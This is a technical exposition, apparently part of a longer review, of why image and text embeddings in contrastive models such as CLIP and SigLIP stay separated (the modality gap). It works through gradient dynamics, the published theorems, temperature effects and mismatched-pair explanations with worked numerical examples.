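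Let $Q^x(k,i)$ be the probability that image $k$ gives to caption $i$, and $Q^y(k,i)$ the probability that caption $i$ gives to image $k$. A step of gradient descent moves caption $i$ in the direction

$$(x_i - y_i) \;-\; \sum_{k}\frac{Q^x(k,i)+Q^y(k,i)}{2}\,(x_k - y_i).$$

The first term pulls the caption toward its own image. The sum pushes it away from every image, including its own, and most strongly from those the softmax currently matches it with. The pull has strength 1, and the pushes have total strength $(1+S_i)/2$, where $S_i = \sum_k Q^x(k,i)$ is the total probability that caption $i$ receives from all the images. When the two modalities form tight clusters far apart, all the images lie in nearly the same direction from the caption, and the net force along the gap is proportional to $1 - S_i$. The caption therefore moves toward the images if $S_i < 1$ and away from them if $S_i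 > 1$.

The captions that lie slightly nearer to the images are the ones with totals above one. To first order,

$$S_i - 1 \approx \frac{2\,g\cdot(y_i-\bar y)}{\tau},$$

where $g$ is the gap vector and $\bar y$ is the mean text embedding. With a gap of 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, a caption 0.01 nearer than average has a total of about 1.2 and moves back, while one 0.01 farther away has a total of about 0.8 and moves closer. Each modality therefore flattens along the gap. This is their Theorem 3.1: for two clusters that are narrow compared with the distance between them, the gradient first shrinks the variance of each modality in the direction of the gap. The terms that the proof drops are smaller than the one it keeps by a factor of roughly $\tau/\|g\|^2$, so the approximation is better at low temperatures.

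Theorem 3.2 applies once all embeddings within each modality have the same value along some direction. If $Q^x$ and $Q^y$ are doubly stochastic from then on, meaning that their rows and columns all sum to one, the pull and the pushes in that direction cancel exactly and the offset stays constant. Training can still align the other coordinates, and it ends with the same gap vector for every pair, perpendicular to the variation within both modalities. The matrices are doubly stochastic, for instance, when each image's probability is all on its own caption and each caption's probability is all on its own image. In the three-photo batch, lowering $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the total for "a red car" from 1.20 to 1.02.

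### What happened to the free points

Chowers and colleagues ran both stages on free points. In two dimensions, without the length constraint, they drew each modality from a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 0.01, one centred at a height of +0.5 and the other at −0.5. After ten million steps at $\tau = 0.1$, the loss was almost zero and the points had spread out horizontally, but a vertical gap remained. On the three-dimensional sphere, they started with 1,000 points per modality clustered around opposite poles. The clusters were almost the maximum distance of 2 apart, compared with 1.19 in untrained CLIP. The loss again approached zero while a gap remained, perpendicular to the spread within each modality. Neither experiment started with a collapsed dimension in either modality, so training can flatten the clouds without any initial collapse.

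Another run shows that collapse is not enough to preserve the gap. Both modalities started as parallel lines in the plane, with no variance along the gap, so under the constant-coordinate account the gap should have stayed. But a caption near the middle of its line is close to more images than a caption at the end, so it receives a total above one and moves away from the images, while the captions at the ends move closer. This bent both lines, so the coordinate along the gap was no longer constant, and the points finished in perfect alignment.

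The two runs with clouds satisfied the condition of Theorem 3.2 only in their later stages. Chowers and colleagues tracked how much the totals $S_i$ varied from point to point during training, and found that the variation was substantial at first and later shrank toward zero. They found the same for 500 pairs on a sphere in 64 dimensions that started 1.8 apart. This supports the theorem as a description of late training, but only for these particular runs. No one has yet shown which starting positions lead to doubly stochastic matrices.

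They checked the other assumption, that the clusters are tight and far apart, on 50 random initialisations of CLIP with 5,000 images and captions from the Flickr30k dataset. In each case the embeddings lay much closer to their own mean than the two means lay to each other. The accuracy of the approximation in Theorem 3.1 depends on how much closer they are. If untrained CLIP has a centroid distance of 1.19 and an average cosine of about 0.71 within each modality, as estimated in the previous section, a typical embedding lies 0.54 from its mean. That is less than half the centroid distance but not negligible, so the approximation is probably less accurate for CLIP than for clouds with a standard deviation of 0.01.

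The proof of Theorem 3.2 also leaves out the rescaling of embeddings to length one. On a sphere, a step that lengthens the content coordinates makes the offset coordinate smaller after rescaling, even if the gradient has no component along the offset. The slopes in the table above, which include this effect, are positive at every temperature and tiny only when the wrong captions have almost no probability. The gap on the sphere therefore keeps closing, but more and more slowly.

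Temperature should therefore determine whether the gap closes within a practical number of steps, and it did in the runs on spheres by Chowers and colleagues. The gap closed at temperatures of 1 and above, including in a run with 256 dimensions and $\tau = 10$. At still higher temperatures, however, the points hardly moved. Chowers and colleagues suggest that the matrices do not stay doubly stochastic in runs where the gap closes. The length constraint would close the gap even if they stayed doubly stochastic.

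*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* starts from a different premise and reaches the opposite conclusion, that dimensional collapse is the fundamental origin of the gap. The paper proves that, for two cones of any fixed widths, the loss of the central pair is lowest when the cones' axes coincide. The gap appears only when the images must stay in one hyperplane through the origin and the texts in another. The loss is then lowest when the angle between the mean image direction and the mean text direction is the smallest that the hyperplanes allow.

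The theorem assumes that the collapse lasts throughout training. In the run with two parallel lines, nothing held the points on their lines, and the gradient moved them off. The two results are compatible because a collapse into different hyperplanes forces a gap only if it is permanent. Whether the collapse is permanent in CLIP depends on whether its encoders can leave their initial subspaces. The paper finds that the trained image and text embeddings of a standard CLIP model each leave some dimensions unused, and that their subspaces only partly overlap. A permanent constraint would produce this pattern, but Theorem 3.1 shows that training can also flatten embeddings that were free to move.

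### Local minima or nearly flat regions

Shi, Welle and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards understanding the modality gap in CLIP* that the gap is associated with local minima of the CLIP loss. Mager and colleagues describe the evidence as proof-of-concept experiments on the unit sphere in three dimensions. According to Yaras and colleagues, these experiments linked the gap to initialisation and temperature but gave no theoretical justification.

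A local minimum is an arrangement from which no small change lowers the loss. We can test whether a constant offset qualifies by differentiating the identity with respect to $\gamma$. For one image,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial\gamma} = 2\gamma\beta\Big(u_i\cdot v_i - \sum_j p_{ij}\,u_i\cdot v_j\Big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that image $i$ gives to caption $j$. The bracket is the content cosine of the true pair minus an average over all captions, weighted by their probabilities. If every embedding is nearest to its own partner, the bracket is positive for every image and every caption. Reducing $\gamma$ then always lowers the loss, so an arrangement of this kind with a gap cannot be a local minimum. It lies on a slope that is very nearly flat when $\beta$ is high.

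Zhang and colleagues derive a condition for how far such a flat region extends. In the worst case, when all the wrong captions are equally close, the loss for one image falls below a small number $\delta$ once its margin over them exceeds

$$\tau\,\log\frac{N-1}{e^{\delta}-1}.$$

For 100 pairs and $\delta = 0.01$, the required margin is 0.09 at $\tau = 0.01$ and 0.92 at $\tau = 0.1$. The orthogonal pairs in the table have a margin of 1 without the gap and 0.83 with it, so both arrangements are well above the required margin at the lower temperature, but only the one without a gap meets it at the higher temperature.

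For a training run at $\beta = 100$, it matters little whether the points are at a minimum or in a flat region, because a slope of 6 × 10⁻³³ is far too small to move them in any realistic number of steps. The two cases differ when the temperature rises, because the flat region then regains a noticeable slope toward alignment. This fits the closing of the gap in the high-temperature runs. The gap also closed during training in the standard CLIP model with three output coordinates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that local minima are difficult to avoid in three dimensions.

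The derivative rules out minima only when the offset is constant and the pairs are correctly matched, so Shi and colleagues may have found real minima in other arrangements. In particular, the bracket can turn negative when an image lies closer to a wrong caption than to its own, and widening the gap then lowers the loss for that image.

A nearly flat loss also cannot explain how a gap opens where none existed. When Chowers and colleagues started their free points with no gap, none appeared at any temperature. Mager and colleagues started their two encoders with identical weights, and after training the distance between the centroids was 0.75 at $\tau = 0.01$ and 0.07 at $\tau = 0.09$. Something in the training of those encoders pushed the modalities apart, and it was missing from the experiments with free points.

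### When a gap is optimal under the sigmoid loss

SigLIP, a family of image–text models from Google, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classification of every image and caption as a true or false pair. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sig}} = \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-\beta x_i\cdot y_i + b}\big) + \sum_{i\ne j}\log\big(1+e^{\beta x_i\cdot y_j - b}\big).$$

The bias $b$ sets the threshold, which is the cosine $b/\beta$ at which a pair gets a probability of one half. An offset lowers all the image–text cosines, and no denominator cancels the change, but the bias can compensate for it. Substituting the constant-offset embeddings gives the loss of the content alone with an inverse temperature of $\beta(1-\gamma^2)$ and a bias of $b + \beta\gamma^2$. Whether a gap can be optimal therefore depends on which of these two parameters training can adjust.

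With $\beta$ and $b$ fixed, the optimum can have a large gap. Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, prove that a constant-offset arrangement always attains the minimum when the space has at least as many dimensions as there are pairs. In this arrangement, the content is perfectly aligned, the angles between different pairs are all equal, and the size of the offset depends on $\beta$ and $b$. The offset ranges from zero to an extreme where all the images share one point and all the captions share the opposite point, so the embeddings no longer distinguish one pair from another.

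With 100 pairs, $\beta = 10$, $b = 0$ and no offset, the true pairs add almost nothing to the loss. Each of the 99 wrong captions for an image has a cosine of about −0.01, just below the threshold, and adds 0.64, so the loss per image is 63.8. Moving the modalities apart makes the cosines of the false pairs clearly negative but also lowers those of the true pairs. The loss is lowest at $\gamma = 0.69$, a centroid distance of 1.38, where it is only 1.28 per image. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum puts all the images opposite all the captions. InfoNCE has no such optimum in the same setting at any temperature, as Lee, Chang and Sohn confirm.

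If training can adjust the bias but not the temperature, the gap no longer has an advantage. The bias can set the threshold just as well without an offset, and the offset still lowers the effective $\beta$. A lower effective $\beta$ raises the loss whenever the true pairs have higher cosines than the false ones. The aligned arrangement is then optimal, as it is for InfoNCE.

SigLIP trains both parameters, and this makes arrangements with and without a gap equally good in the limit. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, characterise every arrangement that can bring the loss to zero. One threshold, the relative bias $b_{\text{rel}}$, must separate all true pairs from all false ones with a margin $m$:

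$$x_i\cdot y_i \ge b_{\text{rel}} + m, \qquad x_i\cdot y_j \le b_{\text{rel}} - m \quad (i\ne j).$$

For any arrangement with a positive margin $m$, the loss goes to zero as $\beta$ grows, if the bias grows in proportion. An offset multiplies the margin by $1-\gamma^2$. Because the loss falls roughly as $e^{-\beta m}$, the smaller margin slows its approach to zero but does not prevent it. Bangachev and colleagues prove a similar result for one-directional InfoNCE with a trained temperature, except that each image can have its own threshold.

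They also show that zero loss can require a gap. Their Theorem 3.6 applies when all true pairs have positive cosines, all false pairs have negative cosines, and the number of pairs exceeds the number of dimensions $d$ by at least two. Then some hyperplane through the origin has all the images on one side and all but at most $d$ of the captions on the other. For ten billion pairs in 1,000 dimensions, at most one caption in ten million can be on the same side as the images. Perfect alignment is impossible here because every two different images would need a negative cosine, and at most $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can have pairwise negative cosines.

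The theorem applies only when the threshold is close to zero, specifically when $|b_{\text{rel}}| < m$. With a higher threshold, false pairs can have positive cosines, and many more aligned pairs fit into the same space. When Bangachev and colleagues trained free embeddings on synthetic data with the usual form of the sigmoid loss, the relative bias settled near zero, where the theorem guarantees separation. They therefore recommend making the relative bias an explicit parameter, so that experimenters can hold it at another value.

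The theorem fits full-sized models less closely. In tests of eight SigLIP models on ImageNet, a hyperplane separated images from texts perfectly in every model. The average cosines of true and false pairs are compatible with the theorem, but its condition has to hold for every pair. Even with the worst 5% of true and false pairs excluded, the margins were only 0.010 to 0.014, while the relative biases were 0.024 to 0.063. So these models have a gap even though they don't meet the condition under which the theorem guarantees one.

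## How mismatched pairs push the two modalities apart during training

Mismatched pairs can push the two modalities apart even when the loss would otherwise be nearly flat. A pair is mismatched if its image lies closer to another item's caption than to its own, or its caption lies closer to another item's image. When there are enough of these pairs, moving the modalities apart lowers the loss. "Mismatched" describes the positions of the embeddings, not the accuracy of the captions, so almost every pair can be mismatched in an untrained model even if every caption in the dataset is correct.

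### Two swapped pairs by hand

In the constant-offset model, a gap lowers the effective inverse temperature from $\beta$ to $\beta(1-\gamma^2)$, which makes the softmax less confident. This raises the loss for an image that is closest to its own caption, but lowers it for an image that is closest to a wrong caption, because the softmax is then less confident in the wrong match.

Suppose a batch contains a dog photo whose content points east and a car photo whose content points north, each paired with a caption. If each caption has the same content as its photo, each photo has a content cosine of 1 with its own caption and 0 with the other, and a loss of $\log(1+e^{-\beta(1-\gamma^2)})$. If the captions are swapped, so that "a dog" points north and "a car" points east, the cosines change places and the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{\beta(1-\gamma^2)})$. The table gives both losses at $\beta = 10$,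 and their average when one batch in ten is swapped.

| Half-gap $\gamma$ | Matched batch | Swapped batch | One batch in ten swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.0002 | 8.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.006 | 5.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.88 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The loss of the swapped batch falls all the way to log 2, the loss of a coin toss. The average is lowest near $\gamma = 0.88$, where the softmax gives the nearer caption a probability of about 0.9. This is exactly how often the nearer caption is the right one. More generally, if a share $m$ of the batches is swapped (less than half) and the nearer caption's content cosine is higher by $\Delta$, the average loss is lowest when

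$$\beta(1-\gamma^2)\,\Delta = \log\frac{1-m}{m}.$$

If $\beta\Delta$ is already below the right-hand side, any gap raises the loss. With one batch in ten swapped, a gap lowers the loss only at temperatures below 0.46 if the contents are perpendicular, and only below 0.023 if the two cosines differ by 0.05. Even with that 0.05 difference, a half-gap of 0.75 minimizes the loss at CLIP's final temperature of 0.01.

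This calculation holds the content fixed, but in training the content can move too. Once the captions have moved to their own photos, the force on the gap reverses. In a training run on synthetic data, Yaras and colleagues found that the gap grew while many pairs were mismatched and shrank as the matching improved. The push lasts only if some pairs stay mismatched, for example because two nearly identical photos have different captions.

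### Why a small asymmetry must come first

Under gradient descent in very small steps, the half-gap changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = -2\beta\gamma B .$$

Here $B$ is the average, over all images and captions, of the bracket from the previous section (the content cosine of a true pair minus the softmax-weighted average). It is negative when mismatches dominate.

The rate is zero at $\gamma = 0$ for any $B$, but this equilibrium is unstable when $B$ is negative. A small offset then grows at a rate proportional to its size, so an offset of 0.001 passes 0.5 after only nine doublings. The loss depends on $\gamma^2$, so the sign of $\gamma$ doesn't affect it, and the initial asymmetry determines which modality ends up on which side.

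The same balance exists for free points. The gradient moves each caption along a combination of image vectors, so if all the points start on the equator of a sphere, they stay there. Encoders rarely start in perfect balance, because their random weights or inputs differ.

### Six pairs on a sphere

In the six-pair simulation by Liang and colleagues, each caption sits at latitude $\theta$ directly above its image on the equator, except that the first two captions are swapped. As the captions approached the equator, the loss rose at low temperatures and fell at high temperatures. After Liang and colleagues swapped the two captions back, the loss no longer rose near the equator at any temperature.

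We can reproduce this by hand. Raising the captions to latitude $\theta$ multiplies every image–caption cosine by $\cos\theta$, so the loss at that latitude equals the loss on the equator with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta\cos\theta$. With the two captions swapped and neighbouring positions 20 degrees apart, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.81 when $\beta\cos\theta$ is about 21.

| Temperature | Loss on the equator, no mismatches | Loss on the equator, two swapped | Best latitude, two swapped |
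|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.004 | 2.01 | 78° |
| 1/50 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 65° |
| 1/35 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 53° |
| 1/5 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0° |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 0° |

Without mismatches, the equator is the best latitude at every temperature. With them, it is the best only if $\beta$ is below about 21.

The table uses a spacing of 20 degrees because Udandarao (2022), in *Understanding and Fixing the Modality Gap in Vision-Language Models*, reran the simulation and reproduced the published curves exactly at that spacing, not at the stated 15 degrees. At 15 degrees, the loss on the equator at $\tau = 0.01$ would be 1.19 instead of 2.01, and moving the captions off the equator would no longer lower the loss at $\tau = 1/35$. Udandarao notes that the main claim still holds because the repulsion remains at the two lowest temperatures.

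Udandarao also varied the spacing from 1 to 60 degrees. At 1 degree the repulsion disappeared at every temperature tested, while at 60 degrees slight repulsion appeared even at $\tau = 1/5$. This follows from the formula, because swapping close neighbours raises the loss so little that a gap would lower it only at an extremely low temperature (about 0.0001 at a spacing of 1 degree). At 60 degrees the swapped cosines differ by 0.5, and the best value of $\beta\cos\theta$ drops to about 3.

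### Shifting CLIP's own embeddings

Liang and colleagues ran the matching experiment on trained CLIP. They took the embeddings of 5,000 image–caption pairs from MS COCO, subtracted a multiple of the gap vector from every image embedding, and added the same multiple to every caption embedding. They then rescaled the results to length one and computed the loss in batches of 50, without retraining the model.

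At $\tau = 0.01$ the loss was lowest at the original centroid distance of 0.82, and it rose as the modalities moved together. A second, local minimum appeared when the shift moved the modalities past each other. The rise and the second minimum both faded as the temperature increased, until closing the gap lowered the loss. Consistent with this, fine-tuning CLIP at six temperatures produced smaller gaps at higher temperatures.

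The curves resemble those from the sphere, but they are weaker evidence for the role of mismatches. The experiment tests only one line through the space of possible arrangements, and training had adjusted every embedding with the gap already in place. Moving each embedding separately might close the gap and lower the loss. The sphere simulation also had a control without mismatches, which this experiment lacks. Liang and colleagues point out that confusable images and annotation errors are common in practice, but they leave to future work how much such data affect CLIP's loss.

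### Random starting positions

The calculations so far assume that some pairs are mismatched. Yaras and colleagues prove that random initialisation produces enough mismatches to widen the gap. Their Theorem 3.3 assumes that the contents of all images and captions are independent and uniformly distributed over the sphere in $d$ dimensions. If the half-gap is initially $\gamma_0$ and the inverse temperature $\beta_0$, then in the limit of infinitely many pairs the centroid distance $D$ grows at a rate of at least

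$$\frac{dD}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} \ge 4\beta_0\gamma_0\,\frac{I_{d/2}(a)}{I_{d/2-1}(a)}, \qquad a = \beta_0(1-\gamma_0^2),$$

where $I$ is the modified Bessel function of the first kind. The ratio of Bessel functions is always positive, so any initial gap starts to widen.

The Bessel ratio is exactly the softmax-weighted average cosine between an image's content and the other captions. An image's content has an average cosine of zero with its own caption, since the two are independent. Its unweighted average cosine with the other captions is also zero, but the softmax gives more weight to the ones that happen to be close, so the weighted average is positive. In the notation above, the ratio equals $-B$.

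In three dimensions the ratio is $\coth a - 1/a$, which is close to 1 when $a$ is large, so the bound then grows in proportion to $\beta_0$. CLIP has 512 dimensions, where random cosines are small and the ratio is roughly $a/512$. With the half-gap of 0.59 measured in untrained CLIP, the ratio is 0.018 at $\tau = 0.07$ and 0.125 at $\tau = 0.01$. Because the bound also contains the factor $\beta_0$, lowering the temperature from 0.07 to 0.01 makes the bound about 48 times as large.

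For a finite number of pairs $n$, the theorem subtracts error terms that contain $e^a$. At realistic settings (512 dimensions, $\tau = 0.07$ and $\gamma_0 = 0.59$), these terms are so large that the bound first becomes positive with 95% confidence at about 20 trillion pairs. With fewer pairs, the gap may still grow, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The error terms are far larger than they need to be because the proof allows for random cosines anywhere between −1 and 1, whereas in 512 dimensions they hardly ever exceed 0.2 in absolute value.

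Yaras and colleagues also checked the prediction directly by initialising a standard CLIP model 100 times and training each copy for ten steps on 2,048 random pairs from MS COCO. The centroid distance increased in all 100 runs, by about 0.15 on average. The increase agrees with the predicted sign, but the experiment does not test whether the distance grows faster at larger $\beta_0$, as the formula requires.

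### Two encoders that see the same images

If mismatched pairs alone can cause a gap, one should also open between two encoders that start together and are trained on the same kind of data. Liang and colleagues used an orthogonal rotation to cut the starting distance between a CLIP model's image and text centroids to 0.04, which allows a first test. After training at $\tau = 0.01$, the distance was 0.75, compared with 1.30 for the model that started with its ordinary gap. Training therefore created more than half of the usual distance from almost nothing, and the starting position accounted for the rest.

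The two encoders in that experiment still received different kinds of input. Fahim and colleagues removed this difference by training two image encoders on identical photographs, but the two encoders' embeddings were still perfectly separable at zero loss. They conclude that the contrastive loss creates the gap even without mismatched pairs.

Their design rules out wrong captions, but not mismatched embeddings. The two encoders had different random weights, and a single fixed transformation can align their outputs as groups without bringing each photograph's two embeddings together. The starting loss of 4.83 suggests that the transformation did not bring them together. Guessing uniformly among the 64 items in a training batch would give a loss of log 64, or 4.16. If the reported loss refers to such batches, the encoders began worse than guessing because they gave too much probability to the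 wrong partners. Mismatched pairs therefore probably did push the two modalities apart early in training.

The loss had reached zero by the end of training, which requires every pair to be correctly ranked, so mismatched pairs were no longer pushing the modalities apart. The remaining gap must have formed earlier and persisted because the loss was flat. This fits the small centroid distance at the end. Fahim and colleagues report the distance only before and after training, so it may have been larger in between.

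Mager and colleagues come closer to a perfectly balanced start by using two digit encoders that are identical before training. The encoders' first updates differ only because they receive different distortions of each digit. At $\tau = 0.01$, a two-dimensional plot shows the embeddings overlapping before training and separating soon after it begins.

As the temperature rose across the 14 values, the centroid distance fell steadily from 0.75 at $\tau = 0.01$ to 0.07 at $\tau = 0.09$ and then stayed about the same. The accuracy of the linear probe for modality dropped from 100% to about 50%, falling steeply near $\tau = 0.09$. The encoders learned the digits at both extremes. A linear probe for the digit class was right 92.2% of the time at $\tau = 0.01$ and 97.2% at $\tau = 1$, with a dip in between. At low temperatures, the cosines were well below 1 for true pairs and well above 0 for false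 pairs. At high temperatures, they were close to 1 for true pairs and ranged from −1 to 1 for false pairs, with an average near 0.

Since the data, the architecture and the initial weights were the same throughout, the temperature must have determined whether the encoders separated.

### The argument from irreducible error

Mager and colleagues explain this result by looking at the loss as the temperature approaches zero. The loss for image $i$ is then approximately

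$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j (x_i\cdot y_j) - x_i\cdot y_i}{\tau}.$$

The error for an image is zero if its own caption is the closest. Mager and colleagues assume that some error is irreducible, meaning that the encoders can never rank every pair correctly. When an image's closest caption is the wrong one, the loss can still fall if all the image's cosines move toward their average, even though their order stays the same. Mager and colleagues identify this narrowing of the cosines with the modality gap.

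Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.50 with its own caption and 0.55 with a single rival. At $\tau = 0.01$ its loss is 5.0, and halving the difference between the cosines reduces the loss to 2.6. If the two cosines are swapped, the same halving raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.079. Across a mix of such images, halving the differences therefore lowers the average loss once more than about 3% of the images are wrongly ranked. The threshold depends strongly on temperature, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is about 41%.

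Irreducible error is a plausible assumption for the digits. The distortions include rotations of up to 45 degrees, so two copies of one 7 may resemble each other less than they resemble copies of other 7s. Web captions must cause similar errors, because many of them would fit several images. The assumption fails for the identical photographs used by Fahim and colleagues, where the final loss was zero. Their gap was also much smaller than 0.75, as expected from the argument, although differences in architecture and data make the comparison loose.

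There is a weaker step in the argument. Narrow cosines need not mean separate modalities, since all the images and captions could also gather in one shared cone. The constant-offset model makes this precise. Yaras and colleagues at first give images an offset $\gamma_x$ and captions an offset $\gamma_y$, so that

$$x_i\cdot y_j = \sqrt{(1-\gamma_x^2)(1-\gamma_y^2)}\;u_i\cdot v_j + \gamma_x\gamma_y .$$

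The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax. They then set $\gamma_x = \gamma$ and $\gamma_y = -\gamma$ for simplicity. But the loss is the same if both offsets equal $+\gamma$, and then they add nothing to the distance between the centroids. Mismatches therefore explain why each modality's embeddings cluster, but not why the two clusters form in different places.

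The two modalities probably separate because nothing holds their bunches together. If the offsets are vectors in several dimensions perpendicular to the content, the loss depends only on their lengths, not on the angle between them. Two encoders with separate weights and different inputs can then drift in different directions without raising the loss, and two independent directions in 48 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. At high temperatures, the content spreads out and the offsets shrink, so there is little left to separate. This would also explain why Chowers and colleagues found no gap in free points that started in the same place, since free points lack the separate weights that make encoders drift. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by tracking the angle between the two centroids from a shared start.

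### A gap when one modality cannot move

Udandarao studied an even smaller model in which a gap can be optimal without any mismatched pairs. Two images are fixed on a circle a distance $d$ apart, and the two captions can go anywhere on the circle. At $\tau = 1$, the best caption positions coincide with the images only when the images are directly opposite each other.

| Distance between images | Loss with captions on their images | Lowest loss |
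|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.313 |
| 1.41 | 0.313 | 0.217 |
| 1.73 | 0.201 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.126 |

The best positions for the captions are opposite ends of the diameter parallel to the line between the two images. The cosine similarity of each matched pair then exceeds that of the mismatched pair by $d$, the distance between the images. If the captions coincide with their images, the difference is only $d^2/2$, which is smaller whenever $d$ is below 2. When $d = 1$, the mean of the best caption positions is the centre of the circle and the mean image is 0.87 away, which is the centroid distance.

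Below a temperature of about 0.2, Udandarao's numerical solver returned captions that coincided with their images. This cannot be the optimum, because a difference of $d$ gives a lower loss than $d^2/2$ at every temperature. The solver may have stopped where the loss was almost flat. The thesis reports a conflict between this experiment, in which low temperatures seemed to favour alignment, and the simulation on the sphere, in which high temperatures did. Discarding the low-temperature result removes the conflict.

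The gap in this model depends on the images being fixed. If they could move, they would spread to opposite points and the captions would join them. A similar pressure could act temporarily in a real model if one encoder's embeddings spread out faster than the other's.

Udandarao then tried a more realistic setting with 256 pairs sampled around two mean directions. The simulation covered 2,500 combinations of temperature, dimension, spread, share of mismatches and angle between the means, with 100 random draws for each. Larger angles gave lower losses mainly when the embeddings of each modality were tightly clustered. This held from 2 to 256 dimensions, even without mismatches. When the embeddings covered most of the sphere, the angle hardly affected the loss. For example, at $\tau = 0.01$ without mismatches, the expected loss was between 1.279 and 1.288 for all five angles.

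These results suggest that tight clustering can favour a gap by itself, but the sampling method makes them hard to interpret. The simulation drew images and captions independently, then paired them by similarity. It added mismatches by shifting some rows of the similarity table by one place, which can produce a table that no set of points on a sphere could produce. Udandarao concludes that the explanation based on mismatches and low temperature does not hold under all conditions, and that more work is needed to identify the exact causes.

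### Dimension and starting position

Low-dimensional experiments seem to contradict each other. Fahim and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the high dimension of CLIP's space, because the gap closed when they trained CLIP with three output coordinates. But Chowers and colleagues found lasting gaps in two and three dimensions. Fahim and colleagues cite the three-dimensional experiments of Shi and colleagues as showing that the loss can close the gap, while Mager and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence for local minima that keep it open.

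Comparing the starting positions removes most of the contradiction.

| Run | Dimensions | Starting position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowers and colleagues, free points | 2 | Two small round clouds, 1 apart | Gap remained |
| Chowers and colleagues, free points | 2 | Two parallel lines | Gap closed |
| Chowers and colleagues, free points | 3 | Tight clusters at opposite poles | Gap remained |
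| Fahim and colleagues, encoders | 3 | Ordinary cones of untrained encoders | Gap closed |
| Liang and colleagues, encoders | 512 | Rotated to within 0.04 of each other | Gap opened to 0.75 |

Both outcomes occur in two and three dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain the difference. The gap remained when each modality began as a cluster that was narrow compared with its distance from the other. The parallel lines were not compact clusters, and the cones of untrained encoders are fairly wide for their distance. The runs also differ in other ways, including their temperatures and whether they use encoders, so the starting position is the best available explanation but is unproven.

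A gap restricts the content more when the dimension is low. On a sphere in three dimensions, a constant offset leaves only a circle for the content. If 1,000 pairs are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are 0.36 degrees apart, compared with about 6 degrees if they spread over the whole sphere. Closing the gap therefore makes the pairs much easier to tell apart. In 512 dimensions, an offset uses one direction and leaves 511 for the content.

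Measurements at intermediate dimensions give conflicting evidence about how much this matters. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at $\tau = 0.01$ with a new, randomly initialised output layer, and found centroid distances of 0.10 in 32 dimensions, 0.31 in 64 and 0.66 in 128. Liang and colleagues trained models from scratch on about three million captioned images and found almost no change, with distances of 0.35 in 64 dimensions, 0.34 in 128 and 256, and 0.35 in 512. The increase in the first experiment may therefore depend on its short fine-tuning, since nine epochs at a very low learning rate may not have been enough for the models to settle.

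## How a learned temperature slows the closing of the gap

Once training has matched the pairs, the loss can fall either because the gap closes or because the inverse temperature $\beta$ rises. In the constant-offset model, the loss depends on the gap and the temperature only through the effective inverse temperature $\beta(1-\gamma^2)$, which both changes increase. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 14.3$, which is CLIP's starting value. Closing the gap completely would raise the effective value from 10.7 to 14.3, and so would raising $\beta$ to 19.0 without changing the gap. Raising $\beta$ beyond 19.0 would lower the loss further than closing the gap alone could.

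### How the gap and the temperature move together

CLIP trains the logarithm of the inverse temperature, $\nu = \log\beta$. The gradient for $\nu$ contains the average $B$ from the previous section (the lead of the true pairs' content cosines over the softmax-weighted average), which is positive once the pairs are matched:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\nu} = -\beta(1-\gamma^2)B .$$

Yaras and colleagues model training as gradient flow, the same descent in very small steps that gave the rate for $\gamma$ in the previous section. Since $\beta = e^{\nu}$, the rate for $\beta$ has an extra factor of $\beta$:

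$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \beta^2(1-\gamma^2)B, \qquad \frac{d\gamma}{dt} = -2\beta\gamma B .$$

Dividing one equation by the other cancels $B$ and leaves

$$\frac{d\beta}{\beta} = -\frac12\left(\frac1\gamma - \gamma\right)d\gamma .$$

Integrating from the starting values $\beta_0$ and $\gamma_0$ gives their Lemma 3.1:

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta_0} = \left(\frac{\gamma_0}{\gamma}\right)^{1/2} e^{-(\gamma_0^2-\gamma^2)/4} .$$

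When $\gamma$ is small, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta^2$. Starting from $\gamma_0 = 0.5$, doubling $\beta$ reduces $\gamma$ to 0.11. Yaras and colleagues describe the ratio of the two rates, $d\gamma/d\beta$, as shrinking like $1/\beta$. The ratio eventually shrinks faster, like $1/\beta^3$, because $\gamma$ is shrinking too.

Under the lemma, the gap can still close, since $\gamma$ goes to zero as $\beta$ goes to infinity, but closing it takes a long time. The rate $d\gamma/dt$ contains $B$, which falls exponentially as $\beta$ rises because the softmax gives less and less probability to the wrong captions.

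For 100 matched pairs whose contents are at right angles, with $\beta = 14.3$ and $\gamma = 0.11$, the half-gap shrinks at a rate of 0.00023 per unit of time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If $\beta$ has doubled by the time $\gamma$ reaches this value, as the lemma requires, the rate is $3\times10^{-10}$, about 670,000 times lower.

### A limit on how fast the gap can close

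Theorem 3.2 of Yaras and colleagues turns this into a bound. Besides the constant offset, gradient flow and $\beta = e^\nu$, it makes two assumptions. The first is that the content of every true pair has a cosine at least $\bar\alpha > 0$ higher than any false pair that shares its image or its caption, throughout training. The second is that the initial inverse temperature is high enough for the number of pairs $n$:

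$$\beta_0 \ge \frac{\log\big(4(n-1)\big)}{\bar\alpha\,(1-\gamma_0^2)} .$$

The centroid distance $D$ then satisfies

$$D(t) \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\log(t)^2}\right),$$

which means that, at late times, it is at least some positive constant times $1/\log(t)^2$. The gap may close more slowly than this, or not at all.

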